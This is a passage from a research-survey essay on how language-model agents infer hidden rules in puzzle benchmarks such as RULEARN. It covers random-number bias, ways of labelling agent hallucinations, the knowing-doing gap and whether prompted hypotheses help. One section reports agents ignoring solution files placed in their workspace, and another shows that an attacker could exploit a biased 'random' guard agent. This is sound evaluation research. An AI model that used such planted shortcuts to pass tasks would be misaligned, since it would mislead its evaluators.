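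Much of this seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of each number instead of collecting answers. In all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison, the tuned version chose less evenly than the base version. For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B was fairly close to uniform, while the tuned version put almost all its probability on 17. Tuned models also avoided round numbers and the ends of the range. People have favourites too, and in studies Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people who had to name a digit chose 7.

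Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same for single digits. With its reasoning switched off, OLMo 3 7B Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%. Neither a higher temperature nor reasoning before the answer fixed the problem in the models they tested. They also told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random. An attacker who had learned which server the agent inspected least and attacked it would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random guard.

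The bias is weaker in some settings. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models were close to uniform when generating random four-digit PINs, which are much more like door codes than single digits are. Gu and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose digits more evenly when it could see all its earlier choices, although it tended to jump away from recent ones. An agent in the Escape Room can see its earlier codes, so its guesses may look well spread.

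Running an agent several times is a poor way to find out whether it is guessing, because guesses can also be consistent between runs. GPT-4o can make the same arbitrary choice 97 times out of 100. In the final version of RULEARN, He and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model repeat its answer whether it guessed or inferred it.

Changing the evidence is more informative, but it can't prove that an answer was an inference. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The model clearly read the instruction and could describe the right proportions when asked, but it always gave the likelier answer. An agent may likewise give the same hypothesis every time, even when the evidence only slightly favours it.

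It also helps to know which numbers a model tends to pick. To find out, one can ask it many times for a random three-digit code, without showing it a gallery, and compare the answers with the codes it enters in the puzzle. These habits can be regular enough to identify a model from a list of numbers it has produced, which is the aim of *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026). A model that often picks 1, 2 and 3 will succeed by luck more often than uniform guessing would, and one that often picks 7 will succeed less often, because few galleries have seven paintings of one type in one colour.

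A control agent meant to guess at random should get its randomness from outside the model. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to turn it into a digit. Models with at least 4 billion parameters produced digits that passed a statistical test of uniformity. Letting a model generate random numbers by running code was less reliable, because the code often started from the same state and returned the same numbers unless the researchers told the model to set a fresh seed.

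### How published classifications label the error

Researchers who classify agent hallucinations would put 289 in different places, and they disagree about whether a guess is a hallucination at all.

Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" only for actions that contradict or misrepresent the task instructions, the agent's history or what it currently observes. They count clicking buttons at random in unfamiliar software as an error but not a hallucination, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. By this standard, choosing 8 and 9 was a mistake but not a hallucination. Linking the 8 to a painting of a night sky misrepresents an observation, and nothing in the history supports calling it correct. This is close to the distinction between guessing and hallucinating that matters for the claim about RULEARN.

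In some of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, as in the third entry at the door, the record explicitly shows that an earlier action failed. GPT-4o hallucinated in 31% of these cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 38%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model in 7% of those it could process. All three models are from 2024 or 2025.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether they arise in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication between agents. The reasons for 289 fit its definition of a reasoning hallucination, which is a plan that looks plausible but is logically flawed or unsupported. A memory lapse is an unlikely explanation, since the prompt contained both of the door's responses. The paper's general definition also covers erroneous operations caused by overconfidence, so a confident guess might count even if the agent invented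 no clue.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition, counting a run as hallucinated if it ends in a coherent, plausible answer that is wrong. An agent that said it was guessing and got the answer wrong could therefore count as hallucinating, while one that reached the correct answer, 211, through a nonsensical claim about night skies would not. The night-sky claim could also fit two of the paper's 14 subcategories, as a misleading fact introduced during planning or as an incorrect inference from the context.

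Liu and colleagues then look for the step that caused the failure, which they define as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. Taken literally, this definition would make entering 123 the cause of the failure in the gallery, because entering 211 instead would have opened the door. But an agent that is still looking for the rule hasn't made a mistake just because its first entry fails. The definition works better for tasks in which the agent could have got every step right with what it knew at the time.

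People and models find this kind of labelling hard even with a fixed scheme. Liu and colleagues' annotators, who knew the right answers, initially agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step in 41.1% of cases when it read the whole run at once. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read one step at a time. The models' scores probably understate what a current model could do with an ordinary log, because the models are from 2025 or earlier and Liu and colleagues removed the runs on which four model judges all agreed.

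When the analyst knows the puzzle's rule, a short program can do much of the labelling. It can list the codes that fit the feedback, check whether the agent's entry is among them, and compare that entry with the code that the counting rule gives. A person or a model then has to check only each of the agent's claims about the evidence against the record.

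## Why citing the evidence is not the same as using it

An agent can quote the right clue and still enter the wrong code, because using the clue takes several steps. In the art gallery, it has to notice the note about blue, read each painting's colour and type correctly, work out from these that it needs to count, do the counting, and enter the resulting code. It can fail at any of these steps after getting the earlier ones right. The fix depends on which step failed, since pointing to the note again doesn't help an agent that miscounts.

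### Clues that agents see and ignore

Some clues never enter the agent's reasoning. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), they added a solution file to the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle email, notes and calendars through simulated apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution. For three models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning), they counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it opened, ran or called it.

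| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or called it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In AppWorld, the command appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model called it in only 0.5%, even though it failed more than half of the tasks. On SWE-Bench, renaming the file to say that it held the solution to this specific task and should be read first made no difference.

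The agents don't seem to have ignored the solution because they suspected a trap or thought that using the file would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to check what each agent wrote in the three steps after it saw the solution. They found no case of suspicion, and at most 5% of these agents wrote that they preferred their own approach. On SWE-Bench, at least 97% never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, half of the gpt-oss-120b agents that ignored the solution never mentioned it, and another 45% mentioned it and moved on. An agent could have had doubts that it didn't write down. But when gpt-oss-120b saw a solution, it used it 46% of the time at the high reasoning setting and 18% at the low one, which is hard to explain if it was avoiding the solution deliberately.

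When Engländer and colleagues asked the agent, just after it saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. Use fell when they gave the agent a special tool for editing files. The researchers suspect that agents with such a tool start editing without first looking around.

Noticing the clue is probably less of a problem in RULEARN, because the prompt repeats the note about blue just before it asks for a code. The agent that entered 289 quoted the note, so it must have failed at a later step.

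### Misread evidence and computed notes

The agent must next read the evidence correctly. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next playing ARC-AGI-3. They picked eight levels on which one attempt was far less efficient than another. On six of them, the model in the less efficient attempt had found a useful rule and then misread or miscompared evidence already in its own output. In one case it copied a single cell wrongly, and in another it mistook a printed pattern for a match.

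They then went back to the moment of the error and asked the model for the next step again, in batches of 16 replies. Some batches repeated the original request. Others added either five sentences advising the model to check or a computed note giving the fact it had missed. A reply counted as a match if it agreed with what a successful attempt had done at that point. The table gives the matches out of 16 for each batch, separated by commas.

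| Game and level | Request unchanged | Advice to check | Computed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25 | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| R11L | 8, 7 | 3 | 15 |
| FT09, level 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 8 |
| FT09, level 1 | 4, 1, 2 | 1 | 11 |
| TU93 | 0, 3 | 2 | 4 |

Averaged over the five rows, 33% of replies matched when the request was unchanged, 23% with advice and 68% with the note. The model could usually use the fact when given it, but rarely found it when told to look. A correct note could still fail, as it did in TU93, and the wording mattered. In 32 replies, the model never took up either of two computed descriptions of an action that had ended a level, but it took up a human-written correction aimed at its mistaken claim in 10 of 16 replies.

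Better next steps did not clearly improve game scores. Aioanei and colleagues combined such notes with other help, such as action probes and error reports from failing code, and had the model play the 25 public games 39 times with this package and 39 times without it. The mean score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without. The difference of 0.35 has a standard error of 0.67, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 1.7. Most of the difference came from two games that the team had used while developing the package.

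One reason may be that the model often recovers from an error without help. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed plays at a chosen point and let the model continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. A fix that does nothing will therefore appear to work about half the time when tried once from such a point.

Another cue named a colour that had appeared on the board only briefly, between the two images the model saw. At three of the four points, the cue raised the number of continuations that mentioned the colour from 9 of 30 to 29 of 30, but the model completed the level in 14 of 30 with or without the cue. In VC33, the game whose failure had inspired the cue, completions rose from 13 of 30 to 24 of 30. Mentioning a fact helps only if that fact was what the agent was missing, and the number of mentions doesn't show whether it was.

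### Correct facts and the wrong choice

An agent can also read everything correctly and still choose the wrong action. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) paired each choice of action with factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. They tested the reasoning model GPT-6.1 and seventeen fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing out reasoning. For the six most accurate, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly.

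That figure overstates the problem for the strongest model. Many of GPT-6.1's "wrong" actions in the simulated environments were as good as the official answer. The questions may also have left out a fact needed for the decision. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 situations in which four facts determine the correct action. Each situation has a numbered list of four rules, and the agent must apply the first one whose condition holds, or a default action if none does. The record also contains four irrelevant facts, each of which suggests a plausible action that the rules don't call for.

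JEV, a fast commercial model, answered the questions about the four facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when it got the facts without the record, but only 79% of the time from the record itself. In 125 of its 251 errors, it applied a later rule and skipped an earlier one that also held. In another 103 it acted on an irrelevant fact, and in the remaining 23 it fell back on the default. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. An explanation of almost any of these errors could have cited true evidence.

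Adding the four relevant facts to the end of the record raised JEV's accuracy to 97%, while adding the four irrelevant ones lowered it to 75%. JEV did nearly as well with its own earlier answers as with the correct facts, so it already had the information it needed but didn't combine it when choosing. GPT-6.1, by contrast, had misread at least one of the four facts in 60 of its 86 errors. It chose correctly 93% of the time from the record and every time when given only the facts. Its own answers didn't help because they repeated the misreadings.

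In more natural situations, JEV often lacked the next goal. On household tasks in ALFWorld, a text world, adding relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5 points, while stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or heating it, raised it by 16. JEV could name that sub-goal on its own only two-thirds of the time.

### The right rule and the wrong string

He and colleagues give a Reactor transcript in which GPT-4o has the right rule and a correct observation but no workable next goal. The target is CADEA, and the agent hypothesizes that the second string goes in front. It enters A and then C, gets CA as predicted, and concludes that the hypothesis holds. It then plans to turn CA into CAA "and onwards towards CADEA". The agent has trouble using the rule, but its observation doesn't contradict the hypothesis, even though the paper puts the transcript under a heading about observations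 that do.

The reactor can make CAA if the agent enters A first and CA second. But under this rule the reactor only joins whole strings end to end, so any string used to make the target must appear in it unbroken. The target, CADEA, contains CA, EA and DEA but not CAA, so the agent can't use CAA to make it.

Building the target from its end takes four reactions, which make EA, DEA, ADEA and CADEA in turn. The agent already had CA, so it needed only three more. It could have made EA and DEA, then entered DEA + CA to get CADEA. It could also have extended CA to the right by entering each new letter first: D + CA = CAD, E + CAD = CADE and A + CADE = CADEA. The agent's plan differed from this second route by one letter, with an A where it needed a D.

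The printed step ends with the agent's decision to run the reactor, so the agent may have caught the mistake when it chose its inputs. A harness could catch this kind of mistake more reliably. When the rule only joins strings, one line of code can check whether a planned product appears in the target.

Newer models make this kind of error too, even when they calculate by running code. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the model that Aioanei and colleagues studied had the right idea of the goal and wrote a program to search for arrangements of pieces that would meet it. The program left out one piece's offset and found none of the four solutions, so the model rejected the correct goal.

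### Actions that don't follow from the plan

Even a correct plan doesn't guarantee the matching action. The Escape Room agent that entered 101 twice had the correct rule, but He and colleagues note that the codes it entered didn't follow from its rule or its plan.

The prompts may have contributed. The IDEA agent writes its hypothesis and plan in one call to the model and chooses its code in another. The second prompt includes the hypothesis and plan, but its instructions are to reflect on recent experience and say what it thinks the password is, not to work out which code the hypothesis implies. The corresponding Reactor prompt does include an instruction to write out the reaction the agent expects, so a reader can at least compare that reaction with the rule.

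Aioanei and colleagues found a similar slip in a game where the player has to make squares overlap. The model's simulation didn't allow this, so the model proposed pressing right to see what would happen in the actual game, but its next actions began with down.

Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. The best-known measurement comes from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, who used a bandit problem. An agent faces several buttons with different average rewards, which it doesn't know, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in 50 presses. A standard method gives each button a score that combines its average reward so far with a bonus for having been pressed rarely. One common form is

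score = x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the button's average reward, n is how often the agent has pressed it and t is the total number of presses. The agent then presses the button with the highest score. A button it has never pressed has an unlimited bonus, so the method tries every button once before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it still chose that button only 21% of the time and a "greedy" one 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). They define the greedy choice as the button with the highest score among those already tried, so it can differ from the right choice only when the right button has never been tried. The result therefore mostly shows that the model tended not to try new buttons,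 which is a narrower problem than a general failure to act on knowledge. Consistent with this, the model performed nearly as well as the standard method when the researchers made it try every button at the start.

Two later studies suggest that the gap depends heavily on the model. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a three-button version and found that when Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly, it chose the correct action 41.6% of the time. After training for a different task, reading papers, that rose to 50.3%. Choosing at random would give 33%, so the small model's reasoning had little influence on its actions.

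*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether a task needed an external tool with whether they called one. On tasks that all required tools, Qwen3-235B sometimes judged a tool necessary but didn't call one, and sometimes called one after judging it unnecessary. The first mismatch exceeded the second by 43 percentage points, but by only 2 points in the version trained to reason before answering. Mismatches in opposite directions could cancel out in this measure, but a fall that large suggests that reasoning first made actions follow judgements much more closely.

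Gu and colleagues propose that some of the gap arises because a model can describe a random strategy but can't choose randomly. This can't explain the failures above, because the agent didn't need to choose at random in any of them.

### Clutter, letters or reasons made up afterwards

These failures probably have several causes. One is that the relevant evidence gets lost among other material. JEV's accuracy rose by about 8 points when Li and colleagues moved the decisive evidence to the end of the record, and by about as much when they removed the irrelevant facts. Clef, another fast model, gained 33 points from the second change. Adding text can also lower performance. When Aioanei and colleagues put a computed summary of the game into every turn, the model completed 41 to 43 levels per run, compared with 45 without it. Late in a game, the summaries took up 58% of the message, leaving less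 room for the model's own writing. But clutter is an unlikely cause of the CAA plan, because that agent's record contained only the target, two short descriptions of equipment, the hypothesis and plan, and one reaction.

He et al. note that language models struggle with letter-level patterns, which fits that case better. A model receives text in tokens, so CADEA may reach it as two or three pieces instead of five letters. GPT-4o solved only 30% of Reactor puzzles when it knew the rule, but poor planning would also produce a low score. Writing the strings with spaces between the letters, or replacing the letters with whole words, would help separate the two causes, because scores should rise if the letters are the problem.

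Counting may be a problem in the Escape Room too, at least for weaker models. Even when told how to get the code from the paintings, Llama-3 70B succeeded only 48% of the time, far less often than GPT-4o. So in about half of the puzzles, discovering the rule would not have been enough for it to succeed. It may have miscounted, missed a room or entered the wrong code.

A third possibility is that the agent chooses first and makes up its reasons afterwards. This almost certainly happened with 289, where the agent gave the code before any explanation. A language model writes from left to right and Llama-3 70B has no separate reasoning stage, so the story about coasts and night skies can't have led to the code. This doesn't show that invented reasons cause wrong choices, since JEV writes no reasons and still acts on irrelevant facts.

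When a model reasons before acting, its reasoning can strongly influence the action. In the grid worlds of *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted the beginning of a model's reasoning about one decision into another decision, then made the model act immediately. Its action followed the inserted reasoning. Together with the results for Qwen3-235B and GPT-6.1, this suggests that models trained to reason act on their reasoning fairly reliably, and that more of their remaining errors come from misreading the evidence. This conclusion is tentative because the models and tasks differ considerably.

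It makes sense for builders to ask an agent for intermediate results before the answer. In Escape Room, a builder could ask for the number of blue paintings of each type, check those numbers against the record, and only then ask for a code. Li and colleagues went further and let a program choose the action from JEV's answers about the facts, which raised accuracy from 79% to 99.6%. They could do this because they knew the rules. In a hidden-rule puzzle, the agent would first have to state a rule for the program to apply.

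## Giving the agent a written hypothesis

The simplest way to get an agent to state a rule is to ask for one and then show the model its own answer at every later step. The IDEA agent works this way. It solved more puzzles than the baseline agent with some models but not others, and the reason for the gain is harder to establish.

### How the IDEA agent works

He and colleagues give the agent five components. The goal is a short text, such as an instruction to make CADEA. The action space is the list of things the agent can do at the moment. The memory holds its observations and the results of its actions. The hypothesis and the plan are ordinary text that the model writes. The harness then runs a loop:

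1. It shows the model the goal and the first observations and asks for a hypothesis that explains them (abduction).
2. It asks for a plan to test the hypothesis or to use it to reach the goal (deduction). The printed abduction prompts request the hypothesis and the plan in one reply.
3. It lists the available actions and asks the model to choose. One option is to revise the hypothesis, and the prompt says to take it when an observation contradicts the hypothesis or when the plan is complete.
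4. If the model chooses to act on the environment, the harness asks for the details, such as which strings to put in the reactor, and records the result.
5. If the model chooses to revise, it writes a new hypothesis and plan (induction).

The harness keeps offering the list of actions until the agent solves the puzzle or has used 15 steps. Only actions on the environment count as steps, so the agent can revise its hypothesis without using a step. In the first version, the agent also had to choose when to form its first hypothesis, but the later algorithm always starts with one.

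The memory has a temporary store and a permanent store. New results go into the temporary store. When the agent revises its hypothesis, the harness deletes entries that aren't observations and moves the rest to the permanent store. The model can therefore distinguish results that arrived after it adopted its current hypothesis from earlier ones. A puzzle takes about 25 calls to the model, with roughly 50,000 tokens of input and 7,500 of output.

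The baseline agent lacks the written hypothesis, the plan and the option to revise. It reasons step by step before choosing an action, so it may well think of a rule, but it has no separate place to keep one.

One Function Operator puzzle shows how a written hypothesis can help. The function was a constant, *a*, so every input returned the value of *a*. The baseline agent entered 1, 2 and 0, got 6 each time, and then decided to try another number because it still didn't know *a*. The IDEA agent had written down that the function was probably just *a*. It entered one number, got 6 and concluded that *a* was 6.

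### Success rates in the first version

He and colleagues first gave each agent five attempts at each of 60 puzzles. They set the temperature to 1 because they thought forming hypotheses takes some creativity. The following table shows the numbers of successes implied by their 95% confidence intervals, with the baseline agent first and the IDEA agent second in each cell.

| Model | Function Operator (of 100) | Escape Room (of 100) | Reactor (of 100) | All (of 300) |
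|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 → 40 | 21 → 42 | 23 → 16 | 71 → 98 |
| Llama-3 70B | 31 → 44 | 19 → 30 | 19 → 17 | 69 → 91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 → 31 | 3 → 6 | 4 → 5 | 17 → 42 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2 → 1 | 9 → 7 | 2 → 0 | 13 → 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 3 → 1 |

GPT-4o's success rate in the Escape Room doubled, and its interval moved from 14–30% to 33–52%. To see whether a difference like this could be chance, one can compare it with its standard error, which for two success rates p₁ and p₂ from n attempts each is

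√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

For GPT-4o in the Escape Room, the standard error of the difference is √(0.21 × 0.79/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100), or about 6.4 points, so the gain of 21 points is about 3.3 standard errors. Differences of less than about two standard errors could easily be noise. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain in the Function Operator is also clear, at 3.8 standard errors. The other gains of 11 and 13 points are borderline, and none of the three stronger models' changes in the Reactor stands out. In a revision of the paper with the same design, He and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 21% of Reactor tasks without a hypothesis and 24% with one, so the fall from 23% to 16% probably means little.

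The five attempts at each puzzle probably aren't independent, though. If all five always ended the same way, there would be only 20 independent results, and the standard error for GPT-4o in the Escape Room would rise to about 14 points, making the gain only 1.5 standard errors. The actual standard error lies between this value and the one for fully independent attempts. Both agents also faced the same puzzles, which should make the comparison more precise than the formula accounts for.

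The losses of the two smallest models are within the noise. He and colleagues attribute them to the longer prompts, which small models may handle badly. But even when told the rule, Llama-3 8B solved only 30 of 300 attempts and Gemma-7B only 5, so a perfect hypothesis could hardly have helped them.

### The final version and the smaller effect on GPT-4o

For the final version, He and colleagues used 300 different puzzles and set the temperature to 0. Their baseline agent now followed ReAct, a common method in which the model writes a thought before each action. The standard errors in the table are rough calculations from the success rates.

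| Comparison | Baseline | IDEA | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Escape Room | 45% | 51% | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, all puzzles | 43% | 50% | 7 | 4 |
| Llama-3 70B, Escape Room | 17% | 35% | 18 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Escape Room | 3% | 3% | 0 | 2 |

Only Llama-3 70B's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. GPT-4o's overall gain is suggestive, but it is only about 20 more puzzles out of 300, and just six of those were in the Escape Room. So the evidence for GPT-4o weakened most on the puzzle type that led to the claim about guessing.

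The gain in the Escape Room shrank mainly because the baseline agent improved. GPT-4o went from 21% to 45% without a hypothesis, and only from 42% to 51% with one. Several things changed between the two versions, and the paper doesn't test them separately:

- ReAct may have led the baseline agent to form hypotheses in its thoughts, which would leave IDEA with less to add.
- A temperature of 0 may have prevented careless choices that the plan had previously prevented.
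- The new set of puzzles may have been easier. GPT-4o's success rate when told the rule also rose, from 81% to 91%.
- OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o in the meantime.

Llama-3 70B's baseline went from 19% to 17%, so easier puzzles can't be the whole explanation. A better baseline agent can't be either, unless only the stronger model could use it. That seems quite possible, since the value of writing a thought before each action depends on how well the model reasons. If so, prompting for a hypothesis should help less as models get better at reasoning unprompted. It may help current reasoning models very little, provided that the harness keeps their reasoning from one step to the next. RULEARN has no results for such models.

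### Fewer repeated actions

He and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to agents repeating fewer actions. The reactor and the functions always return the same result for the same input, so repeating an action there teaches the agent nothing. The table gives the average number of repeats per puzzle, with the baseline first.

| Model | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 → 0.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
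| Llama-3 70B | 2.5 → 1.0 | 3.4 → 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.0 → 4.5 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.1 → 1.8 | 6.3 → 3.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.3 → 2.7 | 7.4 → 5.0 |

The reduction in repeated actions, averaged over the five models, was 48% in the first version and 30% in the final one. Gemma-7B's reduction in the first version is overstated because the model often produced nonsensical actions that were not counted as repeats. People repeated actions 0.8 times per puzzle.

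In the final version, GPT-4o repeated itself more in the Escape Room with IDEA than without it (1.25 times per puzzle, up from 0.19). Some repetition may be reasonable, because a code that was wrong before may be right once the colour has changed, and an agent that counts the paintings again could arrive at the same code. But the agent might also have been sticking to a wrong hypothesis, and we can't tell which from the average.

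Less repetition probably isn't the main cause of the higher success rates. In the first version, Llama-3 8B repeated itself much less with IDEA but still solved fewer puzzles. Success may also explain some of the reduction, because an agent that solves a puzzle early has fewer steps left to repeat itself.

### What causes the gain

Besides a hypothesis, IDEA gives the agent a plan, extra calls to the model and a tidier memory, and any of these might help without the others. An ablation, which removes one part at a time, could separate their effects. He and colleagues compare only the baseline, IDEA and oracle-rule agents, so none of their comparisons isolates the effect of the hypothesis.

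If IDEA helped only by leading the agent to the right rule, the oracle-rule agent, which had the rule from the start, should do at least as well. But in the first version's Function Operator puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 31 of 100 with IDEA and only 2 when He and colleagues told it the form of each function. That gap is far too large to be chance, so something else in the IDEA procedure must have helped this model, perhaps the plan, which specified what to enter next. In the Escape Room, however, GPT-4o solved 81 of 100 puzzles when it knew the rule and 42 with IDEA, so finding the rule mattered a great deal there.

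In a later analysis by He and colleagues, models found the exact rule in about 30% of puzzles, nearly always in their first hypothesis, before any test. Any benefit from the hypothesis therefore came mostly at the start, and the cycle of testing and revising that gives IDEA its name added little.

The prompts are another possible cause. IDEA's first Escape Room prompt includes questions about how the password relates to "all the paintings in the gallery" and whether the agent will investigate any gallery it hasn't checked. That reminder is useful because some paintings are out of sight at the start in half of the final version's Escape Room puzzles. An agent that explores further after reading it may succeed more often even if its hypothesis is useless. The Reactor prompt likewise includes a question about which two materials the agent will use to test its assumption.

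He and colleagues also wrote task-agnostic prompts, which mention no paintings, rooms or materials. For abduction, they ask the model for "general, clearly falsifiable, explanatory rules" that fit all the observations. For induction, they ask it to check its hypothesis against the latest results. These prompts are the better starting point for measuring what a hypothesis adds in a new environment, because they contain no hints about the puzzle.

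A proper test would include at least three more agents. One would write a plan but no hypothesis. Another would make as many extra calls as IDEA but use them only to summarize its record. The third would receive a hypothesis written for a different puzzle. If it performed nearly as well as an agent using its own hypothesis, the content of the hypothesis would matter little.

### Hypotheses about fixed examples

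Researchers had already tried asking models for hypotheses on puzzles that present all the examples at once. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used 100 tasks from ARC, in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses for each task and condensed them to eight. It then wrote eight programs for each remaining hypothesis, and the harness ran every program on the examples to check whether it produced the correct output grids.

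| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 17% |
| Write programs without a hypothesis | 23% |
| Write hypotheses, then programs | 30% |
| Start from hypotheses that people wrote, then write programs | 45% |
| Write a hypothesis and answer without a program | 19% |

GPT-4 solved 19% of the tasks when it worked from a written hypothesis alone, against 17% without one. It also solved 19% when people wrote the hypotheses, but 45% when those hypotheses were turned into programs. So the rule was often correct, but GPT-4 couldn't apply it reliably without code. GPT-4 also often failed to find the rule. In 64 attempts per task, it produced a correct hypothesis for only 49 of the 100 tasks.

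Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, reached a similar conclusion with a method closer to IDEA's loop. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules, and a program scored each rule h by the share of the k examples that it got right:

s(h) = (number of examples where h gives the correct output) / k.

GPT-4 then saw the examples that the best rule got wrong and proposed new rules, for up to three rounds. Under the study's strict measure, a task is solved only if the model gets every new case right.

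| Dataset | Answer directly | Propose, select and refine |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE (which objects set off a machine) | 28% | 59% |
| MiniSCAN (translating an invented language) | 0% | 85% |
| List Functions (transforming lists of numbers) | 40% | 61% |
| MiniARC (small coloured grids) | 14% | 15% |

These gains depended on having a program apply the rules. When GPT-4 applied its own rules, its success on MiniSCAN fell from over 80% to almost zero. Qiu and colleagues describe models as excellent at proposing hypotheses but poor at applying them.

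Applying a rule seems to have become the smaller problem since then. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on arithmetic with altered rules. Most models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. When a model answered wrongly, the rule it stated usually fit the examples but seldom matched the true rule. Few correct rules would be expected among wrong answers, so the rarity of matches is less informative than it seems. But the fit with the examples suggests that a written hypothesis is now more likely to fail because it is wrong than because the model can't follow it.

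These methods could check a hypothesis before relying on it, but IDEA has only the model's own judgment of whether the hypothesis fits. As a simple compromise, one prompt in *HERO'S JOURNEY* has the model propose several candidate rules, mark each one as consistent or inconsistent with every example, and only then choose. *WorldLLM* (2025) scores hypotheses numerically without translating them into code. One model proposes hypotheses from the results an agent has collected. Another is given a hypothesis H, a situation s and an action a, and the method uses the probability this model assigns to the result s′ that followed, P(s′ | s, a, H). A hypothesis scores higher if it makes the recorded results more probable.

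### Asking a separate model for the hypothesis

*Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed later test of prompted hypotheses in interactive tasks. Its method, TTExplore, splits the agent into an actor and a thinker. The actor writes a line or two of thought and takes an action. After every six actions, the thinker reads the whole record and writes a longer analysis, which the harness inserts into the actor's prompt. The thinker is instructed to look for feedback that is hard to explain, consider what hidden rules could account for it, and plan how to check them. If nothing is confusing, it should summarize progress and plan the next steps.

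The experiments used five collections of text tasks, including household chores in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld, with up to 50 actions per task. Most of the hidden rules are ordinary constraints. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent can't hold two objects at once, and if it tries, it learns only that nothing happened. The table gives average scores out of 100 for partial or complete success.

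| Actor | No thinker | Same model as thinker | Qwen2.5-72B as thinker | Trained 7B thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 27.8 | 30.2 | 34.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3 | 56.5 | 60.5 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.4 | 71.4 | (same model) | not tested |

The second column of scores is the closest match to IDEA, because the same model both acts and writes the hypotheses. The gains in that column are uneven and small, between 2 and 5 points. Most of Llama-3 8B's gain came from Jericho, a collection with only 20 tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B completed fewer ALFWorld tasks with its own advice (57%) than without it (69%).

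A better thinker helped more, which suggests that the quality of the analysis matters, not only the pause to write it. The results on how often the thinker should intervene support this. A large thinker worked best intervening every three steps, while a small one did better every six. Chen and colleagues suspect that poor advice interrupts the actor.

The largest gains came from a small "thinker" model, trained on tasks from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and rewarded when the actor made progress after reading its analysis. With Llama-3 8B as the actor, the thinker raised scores by 33 points on those two collections and by 9 on the other three. It may have learned the rules of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and supplied that knowledge rather than forming hypotheses, so the 9-point gain is the better estimate of what it could do in an unfamiliar environment.

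TTExplore doesn't separate the hypothesis from the plan either, and the printed examples suggest that much of the benefit may come from the plan. In one, the trained thinker considers why an agent can't "go to outside" and suggests that the hallway may lead there. In the other two, the thinkers identify nothing confusing and propose no hidden rule. Qwen2.5-72B points out that a plate still needs washing and recommends taking it to the sink, which is useful advice but not a hypothesis about how the environment works.

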